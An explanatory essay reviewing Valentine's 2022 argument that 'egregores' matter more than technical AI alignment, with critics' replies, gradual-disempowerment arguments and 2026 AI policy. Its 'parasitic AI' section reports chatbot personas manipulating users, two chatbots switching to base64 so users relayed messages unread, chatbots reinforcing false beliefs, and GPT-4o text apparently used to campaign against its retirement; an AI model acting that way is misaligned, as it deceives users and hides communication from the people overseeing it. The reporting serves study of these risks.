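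Many alignment researchers share Valentine's worry that a written description of human values will leave something out and that a powerful optimiser will exploit the omission. They treat this as a reason to develop better technical methods, such as systems that remain uncertain about what people want and keep asking. Valentine's further claim, that nobody can close the gap from the third person, has much less support. When a commenter asked what it would mean for a machine's plans to match someone's subjective experience, Valentine offered a meditative puzzle about the knowing that comes before thought. Valentine also admitted to being less sure of this part than of the rest and to having considered deleting it, and accepted that a purely technical solution, if one is possible, would catch egregores in "an evolutionary blindspot".

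### Problems that a healthier culture would leave unsolved

A commenter who agreed with most of the essay objected to its dismissal of technical work. The commenter argued that making a safe AGI involves hard problems that may take a long time to solve, and that commercial incentives make an unsafe one likely in the meantime. Researchers may well end up serving hostile interests, as Valentine fears, but a good outcome still requires solving those problems. Another reader reversed Valentine's order, arguing that people have to know how to align an AGI with anyone at all before it matters whom they align it with.

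Valentine describes culture as "upstream" of AI alignment, but even if culture is essential, it doesn't follow that an extra year of someone's work should go there. Suppose a good outcome requires both a healthy enough culture, with probability *c*, and a technical solution, with probability *t*. If the two are independent, the chance of success is *c* × *t*. When each is 10%, the chance is 1%, and raising either to 20% doubles it. Where that person should work therefore depends on which of the two they can improve more.

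Valentine guessed that Friendliness is far easier to sort out in a human being than in a computer "because the stuff making up Friendliness is right there", and that, by extension, creating a Friendly egregore should be easier than aligning an AGI. One commenter guessed the opposite, because anyone who tries to align people has to fight every ideology and vested interest that already has a hold on them. The commenter thought companies like Uber owed much of their value to getting around regulation, which suggested that starting again is much easier than reforming what exists. A new kind of mind wouldn't have gone to school or grown up with toxic media, so it might lack the weaknesses that egregores exploit in us. The commenter was still not very optimistic that aligning such a mind would work.

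### A pattern that spreads through people and chatbots

AI free of human culture seems less likely now that the leading systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing. Millidge sees this as an advantage, because models trained this way have a good grasp of ideas such as fairness and kindness. But they can also pass on stranger things from that writing.

In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez described a pattern that took off around April 2025, mostly among people using the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT. They reported that their chatbot had "awakened", and they posted its long texts about consciousness, AI rights and something called the Spiral online on its behalf. Some shared "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in other people's chatbots. Lopez tried a few of these on the later GPT-5, and about half worked. Other users wrote "spores", descriptions detailed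 enough to recreate one particular persona, sometimes on another company's model. In one exchange two chatbots switched to base64, a simple encoding that most people can't read, so their users were probably copying messages between them without knowing what they said.

Lopez followed this up in CivAI's *Parasitic AI* (March 2026), reporting that about 30% of the personas had gone on to some kind of project, such as a manifesto or an online community. TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026) gives Lopez's rough estimate of 10,000 total cases at one point in 2025.

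This is among the best candidates for an egregore that no longer exists only in human heads, but the evidence has serious gaps. Lopez read hundreds of Reddit accounts, perhaps thousands, by hand, and people who post constantly about their chatbot are not typical users. Lopez judged most cases harmful, mainly because the chatbots reinforced false beliefs, but said little about what those beliefs were, partly to avoid exposing the people concerned. It's also unclear how much of the pattern spread. According to TechRepublic, Lopez got similar behaviour from Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose training data ended in August 2024, months before the wave, so it can't have learned the behaviour from the posts. Something in the way companies train these models may lead them to the same themes independently. The seeds and spores are better evidence of transmission, because people deliberately passed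 them on.

One commenter rejected the comparison with parasites, arguing that people who believe a chatbot is conscious and suffering will want to help it, so their behaviour could be misguided kindness. The commenter compared Lopez's approach to a study of Christianity that describes how the Bible gets copied but never mentions what Christians believe. Lopez replied that a host's good intentions don't rule out parasitism, because an ant infected with a mind-altering fungus might feel wonderful too. Both could be right, but it's hard to predict which patterns people will spread without knowing what they believe. Valentine's account of possession had the same weakness.

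In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas argues that the underlying meme is what replicates and the persona is only a symptom, so a persona could be sincerely kind while the meme that produced it did harm. In biology, a parasite that needs its host to stay active for a long time tends to evolve to do less damage. Douglas argues that memes that depend on a long relationship with a user should likewise become milder, but those that pass directly between AI systems would not face this pressure. Douglas predicted that distinct strains would appear by late 2026 if this view was right, though perhaps later if the phenomenon stayed small. In August 2026, TechRepublic was still describing a single family of themes.

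For now, people have plenty of leverage. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025 and brought it back within days after users campaigned for it, some apparently using messages GPT-4o had written. But the company retired it again in February 2026, and posts about the Spiral fell sharply. About half the accounts Lopez originally recorded were still devoted to the Spiral.

### Institutions that no longer need people

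Douglas also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which applies similar reasoning to whole societies and argues that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI seizing power. People influence economies, cultures and states partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly by being necessary to them. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, and it needs soldiers and officials who might refuse a terrible order. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did the policing, the government would have less reason to look after its citizens and less need for people who might refuse its orders, even if elections continued.

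The same thing could happen in the economy and in culture. Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages, so the economy produces what people want to buy. If AI does the work, people will earn and spend less of the money. Ideas also need living people to hold them, which limits how harmful a successful idea can be, but AI systems could produce and spread culture for one another. Kulveit and colleagues think these losses of human influence would reinforce each other, because money shapes politics and culture, which then shape how people and governments use AI. Eventually people might be unable to regain that influence.

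Competition makes the problem harder to stop, even for people who can use helpful, well-aligned AI to notice it and respond. A company that keeps slower human managers may lose to one that doesn't, and a country that protects human jobs may fall behind its rivals. Each can understand the danger and still decide it would lose too much by acting alone.

Like Valentine, Kulveit and colleagues think that institutions' dependence on people protects us and that AI could remove this protection. But they regard today's institutions as fairly well aligned with human interests, whereas Valentine thinks most egregores already work against us. Their argument doesn't require institutions to have intentions, and they expect people to lose influence slowly, while Valentine expects a final moment when that influence disappears. They also recommend steps for governments and researchers, such as measuring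 how much influence people still have and limiting AI's role in important decisions. So someone can believe that technical alignment isn't enough without believing in possession or thinking that technical work should wait.

### Concern about AI in late 2026

Concern about AI has far more support than it did in 2022, when Valentine blamed egregores for the lack of support. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Yet no major bill on frontier AI has become law in the United States. Transformer's *The strongest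 AI bills yet* (2026) described three major proposals that were still before Congress at the start of December.

The support is awkward for Valentine, whose argument implies that the people running AI companies should be among those most thoroughly possessed by egregores. Many of them have said publicly that the danger is real, and rapid progress in AI seems a likelier reason than a general improvement in mental clarity. Valentine could say that the lack of a law proves egregores are still resisting, or that corporate egregores have learned to use the language of safety for their own ends. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made a charge similar to the second, without mentioning egregores, when he called Amodei's plan for legislation "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would use the rules to their own advantage. But if egregores can explain both silence and alarm about AI,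 neither is evidence that egregores are at work.

The gap between concern and law has simpler explanations. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, so its leaders can sincerely want everyone to slow down but keep going themselves, like Alexander's fish farmers. Congress is slow, and the calls from company heads were only about three months old in December. People who take the risk seriously also disagree about what to do. Amodei wants the government to be able to block risky training but opposes a general pause, and safety advocates said a bill that Anthropic had circulated privately was too weak.

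Valentine's explanation would be more plausible if opposition to the bills became stronger as the evidence of danger grew, especially among people with no money or power at stake and no considered objection to the bills. Nobody seems to have checked whether this is happening.

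## The proposed remedy and the dispute over whether it works

### Alignment in the first person

Valentine thinks people have to solve alignment within themselves, and not only as a puzzle about an outside system. He calls this working in the first person instead of the third. To explain the difference, he draws on the writer Stephen Jenkinson, who argues that most people know everyone else will die but don't really know it about themselves. Valentine thinks a healthy man told by an infallible method that he would eventually die of a heart attack would find this strange, but might even feel freer because he had only one threat left to guard against. A patient whose doctor walks in with bad news feels dread, because the patient now knows in the first person that this is going to happen.

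The comparison clarifies the difference between the two kinds of knowledge, but not how to get from one to the other or what an engineer would do differently afterwards. The reader who got nothing from it offered a more practical version. Anyone who helps create a Friendly egregore will also be one of its hosts, so they should create one they would want in their own head. On this reading, nobody can do without egregores entirely, and people need good taste in them.

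Valentine suggests that people choose what they read and watch, ask which egregore their work is feeding, and be suspicious of their own thoughts. Valentine thinks that if enough people do this, the "sanity waterline" will rise, and considers that "upstream of AI alignment". Valentine regards it as insanity to feel a desperate sense of "I must act!" about something as big as AI risk. One commenter argued that there is a healthy way to be scared of a big problem. Valentine agreed but doubted that most people could reliably manage it.

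Valentine hopes these small efforts will compound, since a Friendly egregore should get better at persuading people as more of them "allow it to speak through them". This sounds a lot like possession. Consent makes some difference, but people who join a destructive movement usually think they chose it too, so Valentine needs another way to tell a good egregore from a bad one.

### What makes an egregore Friendly

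A reader asked for existing examples, and Valentine gave five:

- The art of knowing, meaning the sincere curiosity that produced mathematics and science. Valentine distinguishes it from scientific institutions and from fixed procedures such as randomised trials, which people can learn to game.
- Mettā, the Buddhist term for a loving-kindness that makes no exceptions. Valentine means the kindness itself and not the meditation that cultivates it.
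- The clarity about what matters that can follow the loss of something precious. Valentine admits that this is unpopular among transhumanists, many of whom hope to defeat death.
- The training culture of Brazilian jiu-jitsu and mixed martial arts, in which a fighter either forces an opponent to submit or doesn't. Carpentry would serve as well.
- The right to influence any institution that has power over you, or else to opt out of it.

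According to Valentine, unFriendly egregores spread through arguments that hook people emotionally and get them to identify with a side. Friendly ones spread by giving people something valuable, so they do best when people can see that value clearly, and they tend to loosen identity. For example, anyone can work through the proof of a theorem and then ignore social pressure about whether it is true. In another reply, Valentine added that beneficial memes almost never spread through pressure.

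Mathematics and jiu-jitsu pass this test easily, but the right to a voice in government does not. People won it largely through revolutions and mass campaigns, which stirred up strong emotions and asked everyone to pick a side. Either that right is a less Friendly egregore than Valentine thinks, or a good idea sometimes needs a movement with a strong identity behind it. Valentine also says "wokism" is trying to destroy this right, but many of those activists would say they are extending it to people who never had much of it. The test can't settle that argument, because each side believes it is offering something of value.

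### Scott Alexander's objection

The best-known critic in the comments was Scott Alexander, whose Moloch the essay so often brought to readers' minds. He linked to an older piece of his and wrote that he hadn't been convinced ten years earlier and still wasn't. He then named six people who in his view had contributed most to alignment:

- Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who worked on it directly
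- the philosopher Toby Ord and the researcher Katja Grace, who contributed to the theory
- Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran a large grant-making foundation, both of whom helped indirectly

Alexander argued that all six had concentrated on object-level questions, which are about the subject itself rather than how to think. They understood their own biases well, but had learned to do so through natural intelligence, good scientific work and conversation with other clever people. As far as he knew, none had made a project of fighting egregores or awakening to their own mortality, and most would dislike thinking in those terms. He also saw no reason to expect them to be unusually good at plumbing, one of Valentine's examples of contact with physical reality.

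Alexander's second point was that the more people talked about rationality training "more exotic" than a top economics department would offer, the more they seemed to navel-gaze and fight among themselves, and the less they seemed to achieve. He called this a negative correlation and asked why Valentine expected such work to be productive.

Valentine agreed about the training. Watching it happen at CFAR had been a major reason for leaving, and Valentine no longer had the hopes of 2016. A new project at LessWrong, CFAR or MIRI to study egregores would only be "a different flavor of the same stupid sauce". But Valentine thought Alexander was objecting to the essay's style. If stupefaction cuts people off from physical reality, one would expect people who concentrate on object-level questions to do well. Yudkowsky had started LessWrong because he noticed his own stupidity and was horrified,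 and teaching people to correct their biases was already a way of fighting egregores.

Valentine thought the plumbing example was a misreading, because sanity should help a person see which parts of a broken dishwasher they understand and who understands the rest, even though it doesn't make them a plumber. Valentine had also mentioned trucks, meaning the Canadian convoy protest of early 2022, and bet that Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Christiano would be far better than average at devising a policy that would physically clear the streets. If they weren't, Valentine would start to wonder how much of their contribution to alignment was a social illusion. This is one of the few places where Valentine names a result that would count against someone's standing, but it would count against the standing of these three men and not against the theory.

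Valentine claimed to be describing a problem, not proposing a research direction. The closest Valentine came to a solution was "Look at the goddamned question." The essay, however, had ended by calling this work the only thing that seemed worth doing.

Alexander apologised in case he had wrongly linked Valentine's proposal to the CFAR practices they both disliked, but said he still didn't understand the proposal. He asked why, if egregores do harm by distracting people from the real problem, fighting egregores wouldn't distract them too. He also saw nothing wrong with discussing what AI researchers should do, since many LessWrong readers were in a position to influence them. He suggested it might be easier if Valentine described what people should do, assuming the whole essay was right.

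The fullest answer came a few days later from the commenter who had compared aligning an AGI to electing a president. The commenter argued that people who tell themselves "I have to do this, or we all die" stop noticing evidence that they can't do it. The commenter said they would do better to ask whether the task is possible and, if it isn't, what they want to do. The commenter also pointed out that the essay never uses the word "should". Valentine hadn't noticed this and was delighted, and added that people don't need to answer the question to help, but "just have to sincerely ask."

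That may well be good advice for someone paralysed by fear, but it doesn't give Alexander what he asked for. A programmer could sincerely ask what is possible, decide that a particular technical problem looks solvable, and go back to work on it. The advice doesn't explain why this would be a mistake, although Valentine said in the essay that solving alignment can't be an individual's job.

### What the six names can show

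Several people disputed Alexander's description of the six. One wrote that Ord mainly tried to influence governments and public opinion, that most of Yudkowsky's writing was about how to think and how to be a good person, and that Bankman-Fried was a large political donor who probably worried about the quality of public information. The commenter agreed with Alexander about the other three. Another, adamShimi, thought it "incredibly wrong" to describe Yudkowsky or Christiano as mostly doing object-level research, because both had spent so much effort on which questions to ask and how to criticise the answers. He argued that founders of new sciences usually do this, and gave Galileo, Darwin and Einstein as examples. He added that he meant the philosophy of science and not necessarily the "more hardcore stuff" in Valentine's essay.

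The commenter who described Ord's work also disliked any appeal to famous names, because people who disagree may keep quiet for fear of seeming to attack someone important.

Alexander's six successful people would be weak evidence even if he had described them perfectly. He chose them because they had succeeded, and we don't know how many people with the same habits achieved nothing. If one in twenty people in the field took up exotic training and it had no effect, there would still be about a 74% chance (0.95⁶) that none of the six had done it. If one in five took it up, the chance would still be 26%.

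The negative correlation is more relevant because it also covers people who did the training, but it rests on Alexander's impression of the people he knew. People who are unhappy or whose work is going badly may also be more likely to seek out the stranger kinds of training. Alexander considered whether talented people simply don't need training, and replied that the best athletes all train, but that reply doesn't address this possibility.

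Bankman-Fried was one of the six people Alexander had credited with a strong understanding of their own biases. Another commenter asked at the time whether he had funded any alignment work yet. FTX collapsed eight months later, and in November 2023 a jury convicted him of fraud. Alexander could hardly have known, but the case shows how risky it is to judge people's understanding of their biases from their reputation. It is also weak support for Valentine's argument. Valentine called FTX "totally an example" of people's entangled fears producing something awful, but only after the collapse, and fraud has simpler explanations.

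### Do movements against bad ideas end up with worse ones?

One commenter thought that movements to free people from society's bad memes, as a first step to solving everything else, had a success rate of zero, and that their members almost always ended up "possessed by worse memes". The commenter made an exception for people who shed bad ideas as a side effect of trying to get good at something.

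Another reader offered the scientific revolution and the Enlightenment as successes. The first commenter replied that the scientists involved developed better ways of thinking because they wanted to know how objects fall or how animals evolved, not because they had set out to detach themselves from society and then decide what to do. The second reader suspected that some of them had also thought more abstractly and noticed that explaining everything by the Bible wasn't working.

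History partly supports the second reader. Francis Bacon's *Novum Organum* (1620) includes a long catalogue of the "idols" that distort human thinking, and Bacon is far more famous for his method than for any discovery. But the method spread among people who used it on particular questions and could see that it worked. The commenter's figure of zero is therefore too low, and nobody in the exchange counted cases. Still, the advice to start from a specific problem holds up, and Valentine's own praise of jiu-jitsu and carpentry is consistent with it.

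Someone else asked how "our little project here" differed from another egregore, or at least a "meta-egregore". By Valentine's definitions it is one, and is meant to be, since the plan is to favour good egregores over bad ones. Valentine saw the art of knowing as the life of LessWrong but also described the community as "still possessed". A member would find it very hard to tell whether they were practising that art or acting under possession on a given day.

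### "Here's the exit"

Valentine applied the theory to LessWrong itself in "Here's the exit", published on 21 November 2022. Its subject is fear of AI, which Valentine describes as a game that people play without knowing it. It works roughly like this:

1. A person has some old emotional pain that they can't bear to feel.
2. Thinking hard about the end of the world distracts them from it, and they come to believe that AI is the source of the feeling.
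3. The fear keeps the body's fight-or-flight system running, which makes the threat seem more real and more urgent.
4. Frightened people frighten others, so the idea of doom spreads and survives whether or not it is true.

Valentine had been through this, most severely in 2015 and 2016, when even the way CFAR dealt with the rubbish at its workshops seemed to bear on whether humanity would survive. It ended in a brush with severe depression and suicide. Valentine's advice is to "land on Earth and get sober" by stopping for a few seconds when thoughts about AI come up, noticing what the body is feeling, taking a breath and carrying on. Valentine says repeatedly that AI risk may be real, but argues that people gripped by the fear can't see the problem clearly and that their attempts to solve it will make it worse.

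The post offers a rule for recognising the condition. If someone's body is in emergency mode but their survival doesn't depend on what they do in the next few minutes, they are not perceiving reality accurately. A commenter objected with the case of a person locked in a room who will die of thirst in a few days unless they find a five-digit code. Trying every combination at one a second would take almost 28 hours, so the emergency is real but lasts far longer than minutes. Another reader replied that calm persistence would help with the lock, but a pounding heart wouldn't.

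That is a fair point about what is useful, but it doesn't show that the rule is true, because a person can be badly frightened by something they understand correctly. The rule also fits awkwardly with the essay from eight months earlier, which treated a patient's dread after a diagnosis as a sign of finally grasping the truth about death. By the November rule, that patient is hallucinating if their pulse races over a disease that will take a year to kill them. Valentine could say that dread and alarm are different states, but a frightened person would need to be told how to tell them apart.

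### How readers responded

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, agreed that decisions driven by deep fear often turn out badly. He also thought that paying attention to the body helps, and had done so to ease his annoyance while reading the post. But he objected to the all-or-nothing framing, in which people are either drunk or sober and must leave the game before they can do anything useful. He expected that almost all the good work in history came from people who were still sorting themselves out. Another reader had watched several friends get stuck on the belief that they had to heal their traumas first, which can paralyse a person as much as fear of AI can.

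Valentine replied that nobody has to be "Fully Healed" before working on AI risk. The claim was "much, much more precise": there is basically no point in people working on it until they have dissolved this one pattern, or can at least notice it starting and reliably stop it from taking over. This only partly answers Ngo, because the claim now applies to fewer people but still gives them an all-or-nothing choice.

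Valentine had written that anyone terrified of the apocalypse was living in an illusion. The commenter gjm would instead have welcomed a post saying that some people's terror about AI comes from pain unrelated to AI, and explaining how they could tell whether theirs does. Another critic complained that readers had to accept a great deal of projection along with the useful parts. Valentine later thanked this critic for a point worth taking in, but strongly disagreed with the critic's account of what the post was meant to do.

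Plenty of readers didn't recognise themselves in Valentine's description. One said their inner experience was not like this, "Not even a little", and that they still thought AGI would probably wipe out humanity. Another said they just wanted to keep the people they loved from dying. Other readers did recognise themselves. One, who had spiralled badly in 2018, wished they could have read the post then. Another said it would have been extremely good advice for them, though they still considered AI a serious danger. A third had often thought about AI strategy as an escape, but had got out of this mostly by finding more secure friendships and other sources of stability, and very rarely by introspection.

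The pattern Valentine describes clearly exists, but the comments can't show how common it is. They do show that people can believe in the danger without ever having the pattern, or after losing it. One reader suggested giving the same research problem to two groups, one in "doom mode" and the other sober, to see which made more progress. That would test whether fear ruins the work, a claim that matters more to Valentine's case than the number of frightened people.

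The post is hard to argue with because it attributes the need for an answer about "the real AI problem" to the addiction. A critic pointed out that one could say the same to a Red Sox fan. A sympathetic reader asked, much as Alexander had in March, what a sober response would be for someone whose daily job is AI safety. Valentine declined to guess, calling the question "too tactical" and expecting people to know once their heads had cleared.

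### Valentine's later position

In a LessWrong profile, Valentine describes the current aim as embodying an answer to the world's troubles through something like "a fusion of game theory and Buddhist Tantra". The later posts are easier to follow than that description suggests. "The hostile telepaths problem", from October 2024, begins with a three-year-old who has broken her mother's glasses and has to say sorry "and mean it". She can't make herself mean it, and her mother is checking whether she does. Valentine thinks people often end up deceiving themselves when they face someone who can partly read their minds and might punish them for what is there. In this account, pressure from other people can make someone lose sight of their own motives without an egregore. The post had 378 points by February 2025, the most among Valentine's twenty most recent posts.

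Valentine returned to AI in 2025 with "Consider chilling out in 2028", which asks readers to suppose that many very clever people carry "preverbal trauma", pain from before they could talk. A critic found it implausible that such trauma would distort so many accomplished researchers' judgement about this one subject and leave their other work intact. Valentine replied that the chance of AI risk being nothing but psychological projection was "nonzero, but close to zero", and that AI safety should exist as a field. Valentine's concern was that memes push up the probability of doom by an amount nobody can know without checking for their influence. Valentine also feared that dwelling on doom makes it more likely, presumably because people tend to steer towards what they focus on.

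This is very different from the 2022 essay, which called most alignment work doomed. Another commenter on the 2025 post restated its argument without the trauma. The commenter argued that predictions of doom or salvation spread easily because the stakes are so large and people are bad at telling a one-in-a-million chance from no chance at all. Believing that the world is about to end can also be a good excuse for neglecting everyday chores. The commenter recommended empirical research and a social life outside the field. Valentine didn't accept every detail but called the comment "a great steelmanning", meaning a restatement of the argument in its strongest form. The advice to do empirical research was close to what Alexander had been saying all along.
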